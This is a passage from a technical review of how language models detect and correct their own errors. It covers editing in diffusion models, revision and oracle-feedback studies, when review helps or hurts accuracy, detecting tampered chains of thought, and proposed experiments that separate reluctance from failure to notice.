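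These results only partly support the idealised calculation. Locating plausible errors became harder, as the calculation predicts, but training still helped. An editor can rank a wrong token below its neighbours even when the absolute odds of an error are tiny. Results for different kinds of error were also mixed. The benefit of training shrank most for operators, whose probability in context rose most, but least for variable and function names, whose rank among the model's predictions rose most.

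*Trust but Verify* found that training with noise that depended on the text, rather than random noise, more than doubled the share of plausible errors the model detected, but only to 35.0%. The study's main test, fixed in advance, was whether training with corruption improved how well the model filled gaps in damaged text. The model passed this test with random errors but failed it with plausible ones.

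These planted errors are all easier than the errors in a typical program that a model gets wrong by itself. Those programs differed from the reference solution by a median of 59 tokens, and every version of the 0.5B model repaired almost none of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this test provides no evidence about error detection. A model might have noticed that a program was wrong but been unable to rewrite so much of it in place.

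Better detection does not always improve what a model writes from scratch. Neither version of LLaDA-8B with added training wrote better programs than the original. A 16-billion-parameter model solved 47.8% of a set of mathematics problems after training with corruption and 44.6% after training with masks alone, but that difference is small for single runs.

### Training on the model's own drafts

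Yao tested whether LLaDA2.1 edits better after training on errors it made itself. Yao had earlier proposed remasking, which changes what happens to a doubtful token but does not fix the mismatch between the errors a model trains on and the errors it makes.

In the first pass, the small version of LLaDA2.1 filled masked positions with its most likely tokens. Its wrong guesses became errors to correct, and its right guesses became tokens to keep. Yao also put random tokens in 5% of the refilled positions. In the second pass, the model read the resulting text, and training adjusted it to reduce

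loss = L_mask + 0.3 × L_edit + 0.2 × L_keep

The three parts cover the remaining masks, the wrong tokens and the correct ones. Training used 50,000 English educational texts and changed only a small set of added weights. The editing rule and its thresholds stayed the same.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Edits per 100 tokens before | Edits per 100 tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
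| CMATH, Chinese school mathematics | 82.33% | 87.80% | 4.26 | 1.73 |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 82.37% | 84.00% | 2.69 | 1.78 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 43.71% | 44.59% | 4.51 | 2.57 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 30.00% | 30.00% | 2.33 | 1.46 |

Most of the gain on CMATH came from problems where the original model had reasoned correctly but garbled the final answer. In one problem, a bus covers 480 km in 8 hours, and the task is to find how far it travels in 24. Both the original and the trained model worked out 1440, but the original then gave the answer as 4440. The trained model still made digit errors of this kind on 52 of 1,097 problems.

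The training text contained no Chinese mathematics, so the model probably did not gain by learning similar problems. But no comparison model received the same amount of extra training on random corruption, so the benefit can't be credited to the kind of error used in training. The extra reasoning may also have helped, since on CMATH the average answer grew from 280 tokens to 435 and the model used about two and a half times as many passes per problem.

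Yao's very different remasking results on CMATH suggest that garbled final answers can also depend on how the program runs the model, so part of the 5.47-point gain here may come from the set-up. On AIME, the model solved 9 of 30 problems both times, but 30 problems are too few to rule out a modest change.

### Why fewer edits can mean better editing

An edit count includes both repairs and needless changes. Suppose two editors each review 1,000 tokens, 20 of which are wrong. The first changes 10 wrong tokens and 33 correct ones, and the second changes 14 wrong tokens and 3 correct ones. The second makes 1.7 edits per 100 tokens instead of 4.3 but changes more of the errors. Its d′ is 3.27, compared with 1.83 for the first.

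An edit may also undo an earlier edit. On one question about dog breeds, the original LLaDA2.1 wrote 7,819 tokens and made 59 edits without reaching a usable answer. After Yao's training, it answered "labrador" in 49 tokens with no edits.

The lower counts could also mean that the model wrote fewer errors in the first place, because the training covered masked positions too, or that it became more reluctant to edit anything. Yao reports accuracy and the number of edits, but not how many edits changed wrong tokens and how many changed correct ones, so we cannot calculate d′ or c, or tell whether the model became better at detecting its errors.

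The Code Revision Benchmark provides clearer evidence that fewer edits can be better, because the location of each error is known. After training with random corruption, the 0.5B model repaired more programs than the original while blanking fewer tokens in the first step (2.87% versus 3.09%).

### Errors that read well locally

Some errors are hard for LLaDA2.1 to fix because it can only replace tokens. If a token is missing, everything after it is one position too early, and the editor may have to rewrite the rest of the block. In *Beyond Replacement*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the small version of LLaDA2.1 to delete tokens and insert blanks as well, which is called Levenshtein editing. Each training example goes through several stages, and each stage after the first starts with the text from the previous one, which includes some of the model's own predictions.

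The method raised the average score on twelve benchmarks from 54.86 to 57.10, compared with replacement-only training on the same data. When the program filled every blank in a block at once, which produces drafts with many errors, the average rose much more, from 27.52 to 47.19. The method added both the new operations and practice on the model's own predictions, so these scores don't separate their effects.

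Wang and colleagues also traced six runs in which they had damaged a block by adding or removing one token. The model repaired three and failed on the other three in different ways:

- In "Let's break this down", they removed the "'s". The model left "Let break" unchanged.
- They inserted "Ric" before "fiber". The model kept "Ric" and replaced "fiber" with "het", which produced "Richet".
- They inserted "Flint" into a phrase about blue fiber. The model deleted "Flint" but also the correct word "of" next to it, and never restored "blue".

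"Let break" is the clearest example of a locally fluent error that the model missed. A high editing threshold is an unlikely explanation, because the study's default settings accept every change the model proposes. The model must have assigned "break" the highest probability at that position. It also had little evidence of the mistake, because "break" was the last token in the block and no later text was available.

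"Richet" shows that a model can leave even a random token unchanged if it finds a way to make the token fit. These examples illustrate possible failures, but six selected runs can't show how common those failures are.

In a larger analysis of 3,024 programs that the model wrote, the tokens it later edited tended to be those it was less certain of when it first wrote them. This is only an association, but it suggests that an error is more likely to stay if the model wrote it with confidence.

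### Planted tokens in a model that can delete

A left-to-right model can also learn to remove its mistakes. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) trained models with 100 and 300 million parameters to write by inserting a token, moving a cursor, deleting the token before the cursor, or stopping. About 5% of the time, the training examples contain a wrong token, its immediate deletion and then the right token. The wrong token usually comes from within four positions in the same text. The loss excludes the wrong token, so the model learns to delete such tokens without learning to write them.

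To test this skill, Diab inserted a token at the cursor in each of 400 partly written texts, as though the model had just typed it. The table shows the probability that the 100-million-parameter model deleted this token in the next step. The d′ values are calculated from these probabilities, with deletions of correct tokens counted as false alarms.

| Planted token | Probability of deletion | d′ |
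|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the previous token | 84.5% | 2.78 |
| Nearby token, as in training | 51.5% | 1.80 |
| Random token | 14.4% | 0.70 |
| Plausible token from GPT-2, an older language model | 5.1% | 0.13 |
| None (correct text) | 3.9% | – |

The model treated plausible tokens almost the same as correct ones. Many of them may not have been errors, since GPT-2 gave 46% of them a higher probability than the original word. But even when GPT-2 gave the planted token a probability below 1%, the model deleted it only 7% to 9% of the time.

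The model also left most random tokens unchanged, although they were the most out of place. It had practised on errors made with nearby tokens, so it had not learned to detect absurdity alone. Diab also trained versions on less text with other kinds of error. When the wrong tokens came from general word frequencies, the model deleted 43% of random tokens but only 15% of repeats. When they came from nearby tokens, it deleted 16% of random tokens and 82% of repeats.

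Practice on plausible tokens from GPT-2 taught the model very little. It deleted 9% of random tokens, 10% of repeats and 5% of correct tokens. This is close to the idealised calculation, which predicts about a 5% chance of deletion for every token when q and p are about equal and 5% of training tokens are wrong. The model had to decide whether to delete a token immediately after typing it, without any later text that might reveal an error. A diffusion model that returns to a token after filling in more of the text has more evidence, which may be why practice on its own drafts can help.

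Diab also varied how often errors appeared in training. The last two columns below are again calculated from the deletion rates.

| Errors in training | Repeats deleted | Correct tokens deleted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71% | 2% | 2.61 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 82% | 4% | 2.67 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 89% | 7% | 2.70 | 0.12 |

When trained on more errors, the model deleted tokens more readily, but its sensitivity to repeats hardly changed. The calculation predicts that raising the expected error rate e has this effect. Sensitivity to random tokens (d′) rose somewhat, from 0.58 to 0.86. A second training run at the 5% error rate gave almost the same deletion rates as the first.

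When the models wrote freely, all but 15 of their 68,526 deletions removed the token they had just written, so they would almost always have left in a mistake that only later text could reveal.

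## What happens after an error is noticed

A model that detects an error still has to locate it and find a better replacement. If it fails at either, the review ends with the same wrong answer or a new one. Such failures may be common, since Gemma 2 2B corrected only 11.8% of the errors that a probe had flagged for it.

### People and models reviewing the same answers

Tao and colleagues gave people and five language models the same tasks twice. Participants first answered from the task alone. They then saw the task again with an earlier answer and a short explanation of it, and could keep or change that answer. The earlier answer was their own or came from another participant of the same kind. In a third version, people revised the models' answers and models revised the people's.

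One task had 709 mathematics questions, each with a selected answer that could be wrong. Participants had to decide which of four explanations led to that answer. In another task, participants rated 908 film reviews from 1 (extremely negative) to 10 (extremely positive), and the researchers compared these ratings with the true ones.

On the mathematics questions, the models revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. On the film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6, so the models seem to have had very little information about which ratings were wrong. This may be partly because the errors were small. The typical error was about 1.3 points, and it is hard to notice that a 7 should have been an 8.

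These ratios don't determine the models' sensitivity (d′). A ratio of 3 could mean that a model revised 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, for a d′ of 0.76, or 3% and 1%, for a d′ of 0.45. Some of the difference between the revision rates for wrong and right answers would also appear if the models just answered again.

Noticing errors did not improve the models' results in mathematics, and all five models rated films less accurately when they revised than when they answered afresh. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean squared error rose from 1.59 to 2.05. The human participants' error fell from 2.43 to 2.00 between passes, though their initial ratings were less accurate.

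The instructions caused some of the harm. They presented the earlier answer as another annotator's, even when it was the model's own, and asked the model to agree or disagree. Tao and colleagues repeated the film ratings with a neutral prompt that asked for a change only if the model could identify a specific error. The models revised far less often, and the harm shrank but did not disappear. The researchers did not try the neutral prompt on the mathematics questions, so the ratios of 3 to 21 may also depend on the wording.

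### Telling a model that its answer is wrong

To test correction separately from detection, Tao and colleagues told the models whether each of their first answers to the mathematics questions was right. They call this an oracle test because the message comes from someone who knows the correct answer. If an answer was wrong, the model had to reconsider the question without being told which option was correct.

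A model that ruled out its first answer and chose at random among the other three would be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 recovered the right answer in 41.3% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 37.2%, GPT-4o in 33.4%, Mistral Large in 17.1% and Llama-3.1-405B in 16.8%.

DeepSeek-R1 and Claude had the two highest rates, but both could plausibly have done this well by chance, since DeepSeek-R1 had got only about 37 questions wrong and Claude about 121. The two lowest rates come from about 160 and 180 questions and are too far below 33.3% to be due to chance.

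Recovery below chance means that something pulled these models towards wrong options. They may have repeated the answer they had just heard was wrong. If a model does this in a share r of cases and otherwise guesses among the other three options, its recovery rate is

(1 − r) ÷ 3

To account for Llama's 16.8%, r would have to be about 50%. Alternatively, Llama may have dropped its first answer and moved to another tempting wrong one. Tao and colleagues do not report how often the models repeated a rejected answer, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

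Other work suggests that repeating earlier answers may be part of the explanation. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After every wrong answer, another model that knew the solution explained what was wrong without revealing the answer. On multiple-choice questions, the models often stayed with one or two options throughout. With four options, a model that never repeated a rejected answer would need at most four attempts.

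Jiang and colleagues then had two models write 25 answers per attempt and discarded any that the model had already tried. This worked better than raising the temperature alone, but the models still improved less than they would have if they had fully used the feedback. A model's confidence in its first answer did not predict how much it improved. This is some evidence against Tao and colleagues' suggestion that a correct warning often fails to change a confident wrong belief.

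A rejected answer left in the context may itself make the model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six small models (at most 1.7 billion parameters) that wrote tool calls or repaired programs. Gumaan put a failed action and its error message into the context and measured how likely the model was to write the same action again. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

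Most of the effect came from the text of the action, not from the error message. When a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, 83% of the effect remained. Telling the model not to repeat the action did not help, but replacing the action with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Gumaan had planted the failed actions, and the oracle test used far larger models, so the size of the effect could be very different in that test.

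In Gumaan's tests, simply deleting the failed attempt made the model more likely to repeat it exactly. Deletion restored the context the model had before its mistake, and at temperature 0 the same context leads to the same action.

### Knowing where the error is

An older experiment avoided this problem by deleting the faulty step and requiring a different one. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions from Google's PaLM 2, marked the first mistake, if any, in each, and tested whether five models could find it. The best, GPT-4, located the mistake or correctly found none in 52.9% of cases.

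To test repair separately, the researchers removed the first wrong step and everything after it. PaLM 2 then rewrote the step, with up to eight tries to produce a different one, and finished the solution. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers spoilt, true location | Right answers spoilt, random location |
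|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Some solutions with a right answer also contained a mistake, which is why there was something to spoil even with the true location.

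Tyen and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle to self-correction is finding mistakes. Telling PaLM 2 where the mistake was helped on every task, but 56% to 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so repair was a serious obstacle too. Their procedure also removed the wrong text from the model's input, which an ordinary review doesn't do.

According to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, restarting from a point before the first error makes a correct solution more likely. If the model restarts from a later step, the error stays in the text it builds on. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models often can't identify the first wrong step even with a correct solution to compare against.

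Hints that leave the wrong solution in view seem to help less. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini corrected 16.9% of wrong solutions without a hint, 19.1% when a detector marked the suspicious paragraphs and 19.9% when it marked the suspicious tokens. The paper describes the last figure as approaching the result when the true locations of the errors were marked. If so, about four in five wrong solutions remained uncorrected even with those locations marked.

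Li treats detection, localisation and correction as three separate abilities. The results for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku have already shown that a model's ability to detect errors is a poor guide to its ability to correct them. Localisation is harder to assess because Li did not score it directly. Instead, each model wrote its own hint about where its error was, then used that hint to try to correct the solution.

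| Model | Errors | Reported as wrong | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 137 | 45 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 | 43 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 |

Li writes in the abstract that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek corrected more errors with hints than without. For the other two models, a hint that points to the wrong step may be worse than none because it directs them away from the real mistake. This explanation is compatible with Tyen and colleagues' finding that models benefit from being told an error's true location.

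Li also argues that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to correct. DeepSeek solved 94% of the problems and corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%. The idea is plausible, but DeepSeek made only 30 errors, too few to establish it. The 95% interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models.

### New information and further computation

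Tao and colleagues offer a general reason why review so often fails. They argue that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by rereading its own answer, because that answer contains no outside information. In mathematical terms,

H(Y | X, A) = H(Y | X)

Here Y is the right answer, X is the question together with everything stored in the model, and A is the model's first answer. H is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows the items after the bar. The model produced A from X and random sampling, so A adds no information about Y beyond what X already provides.

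The equation is correct, but it describes someone who has already drawn every possible conclusion from X. For example, the question of whether 391 is prime fully determines its answer, so H is zero before anyone has done any work. A model can still be wrong because it has not yet done the division. If it first answers "yes" and then tries dividing by small primes, it finds that 391 = 17 × 23 and corrects itself without any new information.

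Theories of information for observers with limited computing power allow for this. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures how much information an observer can extract from data with the methods available to it, and shows that computation can increase this amount. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument, using the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone.

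Further computation can't supply a fact that a model never learned, such as a town's latitude. The model needs a map or a search for that. Careful reading of a film review can improve the model's estimate of the accompanying score, but some uncertainty remains because the review doesn't fully determine the score.

The human results also count against the general claim. In the second pass, people saw the same material as the models and received no outside information, yet they improved on all three tasks. If the equation ruled out improvement through review, it would do so for people too.

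One model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also improved slightly. On 250 questions about the order of events, it averaged 54.8% when revising and 53.0% when answering afresh, a difference of four or five questions. The paper states that no model improved significantly, but its own statistical test found this gain significant (p = 0.002).

Most of the models could also do little further computation in the second pass, because they were asked for only an answer and a comment of one or two sentences. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before answering, but it had already got 94.8% of the mathematics questions right, so it had little room to improve. The lack of improvement is therefore better evidence about short reviews than about what a longer check could achieve.

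Stav and colleagues provide a much clearer counterexample. They gave five models 234 logic puzzles called SAT problems. Each puzzle lists conditions such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", and the model has to set every variable to true or false so that all the conditions hold. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one is easy because the model only has to go through the list. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) suggests that this difference in difficulty may be why models are often better at judging answers than at producing them.

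The models reviewed their solutions without tools or feedback. Accuracy rose in all five:

| Model | Accuracy before review | Accuracy after review | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 58% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 1% |
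| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last two columns convert the paper's figures into shares of the wrong and right first answers. On average, review removed about 66% of the errors.

Answering again with the same prompt would probably not repair so many answers and spoil so few. Unlike the first prompt, the review prompt told the models to check every condition in turn. Some of the gain may come from that instruction, and a fairer comparison would include it in both prompts. But the instruction contained no information about the solution to any particular puzzle.

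Gains on other tasks were smaller and less consistent. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy it is to check answers in 23 kinds of reasoning problem. Accuracy gains from review were larger where answers were easier to check (correlation 0.65) and where problems needed more reasoning (0.54). Review lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on film recommendations, which scored low on both measures. The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic grid puzzles, which scored very high for reasoning but only 36 out of 100 for ease of checking.

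### When leaving an answer alone is right

A model can have good evidence that an answer is wrong and still be right to keep it. Suppose it gives its first answer to a four-option question a 40% chance of being right, and each of the other three 20%. The first answer is more likely wrong than right, but switching to another would lower the model's expected score. The model could keep the answer and report its doubt.

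The same reasoning applies to reviewing a whole set of answers. Let R be the share of wrong answers that a review repairs and H the share of right answers that it spoils. (This H has nothing to do with uncertainty.) From Zhang's formula for the change in accuracy, it follows that review pays only if accuracy before the review is below

R ÷ (R + H)

Zhang's counts show how this works in practice.

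| Model and test | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoilt | Accuracy before review | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 381 of 1,089 | 44 of 230 | 17.4% | 64.7% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school mathematics | 130 of 270 | 44 of 1,049 | 79.5% | 92.0% | +6.5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, reading questions | 96 of 463 | 40 of 2,807 | 85.8% | 93.6% | +1.7 |
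| Llama-3.1-70B, reading questions | 122 of 349 | 159 of 2,921 | 89.3% | 86.5% | −1.1 |

Both Llama models corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the larger model changed only 5.4%. Review still helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one, because the larger one started with far more right answers.

The procedure used by Tyen and colleagues has the same limit, even when it is given the true location of every mistake. At their rates for the task of tracking shuffled objects, a model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

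These figures give equal weight to repaired and spoilt answers. OLMo-3.1-32B repaired 96 answers and spoilt 40, so its review does more harm than good if spoiling an answer is more than 2.4 times as bad as repairing one is good.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if a model keeps reviewing, and R and H stay the same in every round, its accuracy moves towards the break-even point, R ÷ (R + H), wherever it starts. After t rounds, its distance from that point is (1 − R − H)ᵗ times the original distance. Llama-3.1-8B would go from 17.4% to 43.0% after one review and 54.7% after two, and would never pass its break-even point of 64.7%. A model that starts above its break-even point would get worse with each round.

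Yang and colleagues compared these predictions with five rounds of review in eight models and found a close match. They prompted the models by asking the question again, so R and H might be less stable with other instructions, for instance if the model repaired its easiest errors first.

Low accuracy alone is not a reason to review. In Zhang's study, Qwen2.5-7B solved only 21.7% of the school mathematics problems, and review lowered this to 20.9%.

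Reviewing only the answers that are likely to benefit would be better than reviewing all or none of them. Zhang trained small classifiers to choose these answers, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. On reading questions, reviewing every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but selective review raised it to 86.0%. But on a set of cause-and-effect questions, reviewing every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective review left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every classifier was tested on separate data.

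Confidence may be the wrong signal for deciding whether to revise an answer, since at best it shows whether the answer is wrong, not whether the model can improve it. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's activations predicted which errors it could correct, while none of the behavioural signals they tested did.

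## Experiments that separate reluctance from failure to notice

In an ordinary review, the experimenter sees only a changed or unchanged text, and either result has several possible explanations. To tell them apart, the experimenter can keep the text the same and vary the model's task. Two studies from 2026 do part of this. In one, researchers warn models that someone may have altered their reasoning. In the other, they give a model's own off-topic text back to it in a fresh run.

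### Warning a model that its text may have changed

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested whether four open-weight reasoning models could tell that someone had altered their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The questions came from three tests, with 198 on graduate-level science, 200 on a range of academic subjects and 30 from a mathematics competition. The researchers altered half of the chains by inserting an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest, deleting the second half of the chain, or replacing all of it with another model's reasoning about the same problem. They then put each chain, altered or not, back into the model's turn and asked the model whether anyone had modified it.

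Without a warning, the models did not comment on missing halves or replaced chains. Napa and colleagues describe this as detection at chance level, but a model that never objects scores 50% whatever it has noticed, because it is right about the half of the chains that nobody altered. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 0, so we can't tell from them whether it is unable to detect the changes or just very reluctant to mention them.

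With a warning, accuracy was modestly above 50%, but the difference was often not statistically significant. Even when half of the chain was missing, most results on the two larger tests, which have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, were consistent with guessing.

Napa and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at detecting changes, but accuracy alone can't establish this because it combines hits and false alarms. Model A from the earlier example, which flags 30% of wrong texts and 2% of correct ones, would score only 64% on such a test despite a d′ of 1.53. A model with a neutral criterion would get the same score with a d′ of 0.72.

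Another of their tests avoided this problem because the model did not have to decide whether to object. The researchers altered one step in every chain, told the model what kind of change they had made, and asked where it was. On the academic questions, all four models found fewer than one in ten of the deleted or paraphrased steps. They found the inserted rainforest sentence in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, depending on the model.

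Reluctance to object can't explain the failures to find deleted and paraphrased steps. However, a good paraphrase contains no error, so missing one is weak evidence about error detection. The successes are also hard to interpret. Kimi K2.5 found one deletion because the chain jumped from answer option G to option I, and one paraphrase because the sentence lacked the "This means" used for the other options. Both clues show that someone edited the text, but neither involves a false statement.

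The rainforest sentence was easy to find largely because it was off topic. In a version where the model had to notice the change while continuing its reasoning, the researchers replaced the rainforest sentence with a relevant one that did not follow from the previous step, and accuracy fell below 50% for every model. A score that low means either the models flagged unaltered chains more often than altered ones, or the scoring program counted missing verdicts as mistakes.

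The models detected changes in other models' reasoning about as well as changes in their own. On the academic questions, none of the differences was statistically significant. Both kinds of reasoning appeared in the same part of the conversation, and the model always had to give a verdict, so the result fits Khullar's finding that naming a different author matters much less than moving the text. However, the researchers ran each question only once and could test only models that let users insert reasoning, which excludes the leading proprietary ones.

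### What makes a model correct itself

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) made models go off topic by steering their activations towards an unrelated subject. For example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then added "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question, even though the steering continued. The researchers call this recovery endogenous steering resistance.

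Steered models rarely recovered by restarting their answers. The 70B model restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and the new attempt was better in about half of those cases, or 3.8% of all steered responses. Four smaller models recovered this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 responses.

A steered model that restarts its answer could have detected the disturbance in its activations, or it could have detected that its text was off topic. To separate these possibilities, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered responses and had the same model continue them without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering.

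Reading the text was therefore enough to trigger a restart, without a separate monitor of internal disturbance. The texts came from responses in which the steered model had corrected itself, so they may have been unusually likely to prompt a correction.

The unsteered model carried on without an explicit restart at least 86% of the time, even though the text was plainly off topic. If the ordinary unsteered responses, which contained no restarts, serve as the correct texts, these rates give a d′ of about 2 or more and a c above 2, which looks like a high criterion. But the scoring counted only explicit restarts, so it may have missed responses in which the model drifted back to the topic without announcing it. The researchers tried a broader scoring method, but it gave its highest-rated responses an average of 8.2 out of 10 for recovery, while a human gave them 3.3.

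Telling the steered 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of responses in which it restarted from 7.4% to 31.7%. The share of restarts that improved the answer stayed at about half. A lower criterion for restarting would produce this pattern, but to confirm that explanation, researchers would also need to measure how often the same instruction causes restarts in on-topic text. Fine-tuning a smaller model on examples of self-correction also led to more restarts but no higher rate of success.

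McKenzie and colleagues also looked for activations that influence restarts and identified 26 features, or directions in the activations, that differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Removing these features lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features did not lower the rate of successful recovery. The identified features contribute to restarts, but about half were more active for on-topic text, so they are not simply error detectors.

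### A combined experiment on matched texts

Neither study compares false statements with true ones in otherwise identical text. A better experiment would start with questions that a model solves in some runs and fails in others, as Theron's did. The model's solutions then provide four kinds of text for each question:

| Text | Example | How the experimenter obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 5 + 8 = 13 | A correct solution by the model |
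| Random corruption | 5 + 8 = violin | The clean text with one token replaced at random |
| Planted plausible error | 5 + 8 = 16 | The clean text with one wrong but natural-looking result |
| Own error | 5 + 8 = 12 | A wrong solution by the model |

In longer solutions, the experimenter should carry the plausible error through to the final answer. Otherwise the model can find it by checking whether two numbers match, as the models in Bertolazzi's study did. The experimenter should also pair each of the model's own errors with a corrected version that keeps the original wording wherever possible. A different correct solution might vary in length or style, and the model could respond to those differences.

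The model takes four tests on these texts, each in a new conversation so that one test can't reveal the answer to another.

1. Free editing: The model gets the finished text and may return it with or without changes. The experimenter counts edits to wrong and correct texts.
2. Report without editing: The model lists any errors but does not write a new answer. This removes the need to find a correction.
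3. Forced location: The experimenter says that the text contains one error, and the model has to pick the faulty step. The experimenter then reveals the true location and requires a replacement.
4. Two-version choice: The model sees the original and the altered version and has to say which is correct.

Stav and colleagues have already written a prompt suited to the report. It tells the model not to assume the answer is right or wrong, to flag only specific mistakes, and not to generate a new answer. The model can reply "No errors found."

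Reporting an error still involves a criterion, and a model's preference for one answer word can distort the measurement of it. Reversed questions like those Dong and colleagues used can separate the criterion from the preference. Suppose the measured criterion, c, is 1.6 when "Yes" means "there is an error" and 0.4 when "No" means the same. The average, 1.0, estimates the criterion for reporting an error, and half the difference, 0.6, estimates the preference for "No".

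Forced location needs a baseline too, because a model may tend to pick the last step or the longest one. The experimenter can give the same instruction with correct versions of the texts and record which steps the model picks. If the model detects the error, it should pick the faulty step more often than it picks the same step in the correct version.

### Why a choice between two versions largely removes the criterion

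A model judging a single text needs a threshold for how much evidence of error is enough to call the text wrong. If it compares two versions instead, it only has to pick the one with less evidence of error. Reluctance to call anything wrong applies equally to both versions, so it doesn't affect the choice.

With the equal-width bell curves used earlier, let the evidence for the correct version have a mean of 0 and the evidence for the wrong version a mean of d′. Both have a standard deviation of 1. If the two are independent, their difference has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The model chooses correctly whenever the wrong version has more evidence of error, so

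expected accuracy = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

The same formula converts d′ into an AUROC.

Model A, with a d′ of 1.53, should choose correctly about 86% of the time, and model B, with a d′ of 0.15, about 54% of the time. Both edit 30 of 100 errors when they can edit freely, but they differ clearly when they have to choose. Testing whether model B does better than guessing would take far more texts, with about 1,100 pairs needed for an 80% chance of distinguishing 54% from 50% at the usual significance level.

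One remaining bias is that a model may prefer whichever version comes first. Suppose this bias is equivalent to one standard deviation of evidence for model A. The model would then choose correctly 96% of the time when the correct version comes first and 65% when it comes second. The simple average is 80%, which is too low. Converting both rates with the function z, averaging the results and converting back gives 86% again.

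Showing both versions also tells the model where the error must be, because that is where the versions differ. The model might then solve that step again and choose correctly, even though it noticed nothing when it read the original alone. To check for this, the experimenter can ask the model to rate its confidence in each version in a separate conversation, then count how often the correct version gets the higher rating.

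Direct comparison can also let an irrelevant difference decide the result. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested models that judge the quality of speech. One model gave a recording nearly the same score after a second of silence was added to both ends. But when the model had to choose between the two recordings, its preference for the padded one was 0.069, where 0.5 would mean no preference. Differences in length or formatting could have a similar effect for text, which is another reason to change as little as possible between versions.

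### Changing how willing the model is to edit

If reluctance keeps errors in place, changing the consequences of an edit should change how often the model edits while leaving d′ roughly the same. The experimenter could tell the model that it loses four points for a missed error and one for a needless edit, and swap the penalties in another condition. The score should depend on whether the model edits the faulty part, not on whether the new text is right, so that poor repair skills don't discourage it from editing.

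*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a general rule for the best criterion, c. By that rule, with equal numbers of wrong and correct texts, an ideal editor would set c to ln(0.25) ÷ d′ if missing an error is four times as bad as making a needless edit, and to ln(4) ÷ d′ if a needless edit is four times as bad.

| Costs | Best c for a d′ of 1.53 | Wrong texts edited | Correct texts edited |
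|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors cost four times as much | −0.91 | 95% | 56% |
| Equal costs | 0 | 78% | 22% |
| Needless edits cost four times as much | 0.91 | 44% | 5% |

An ideal editor with a d′ of only 0.15 would edit almost everything in the first condition and almost nothing in the last, because its evidence is too weak to outweigh the penalties.

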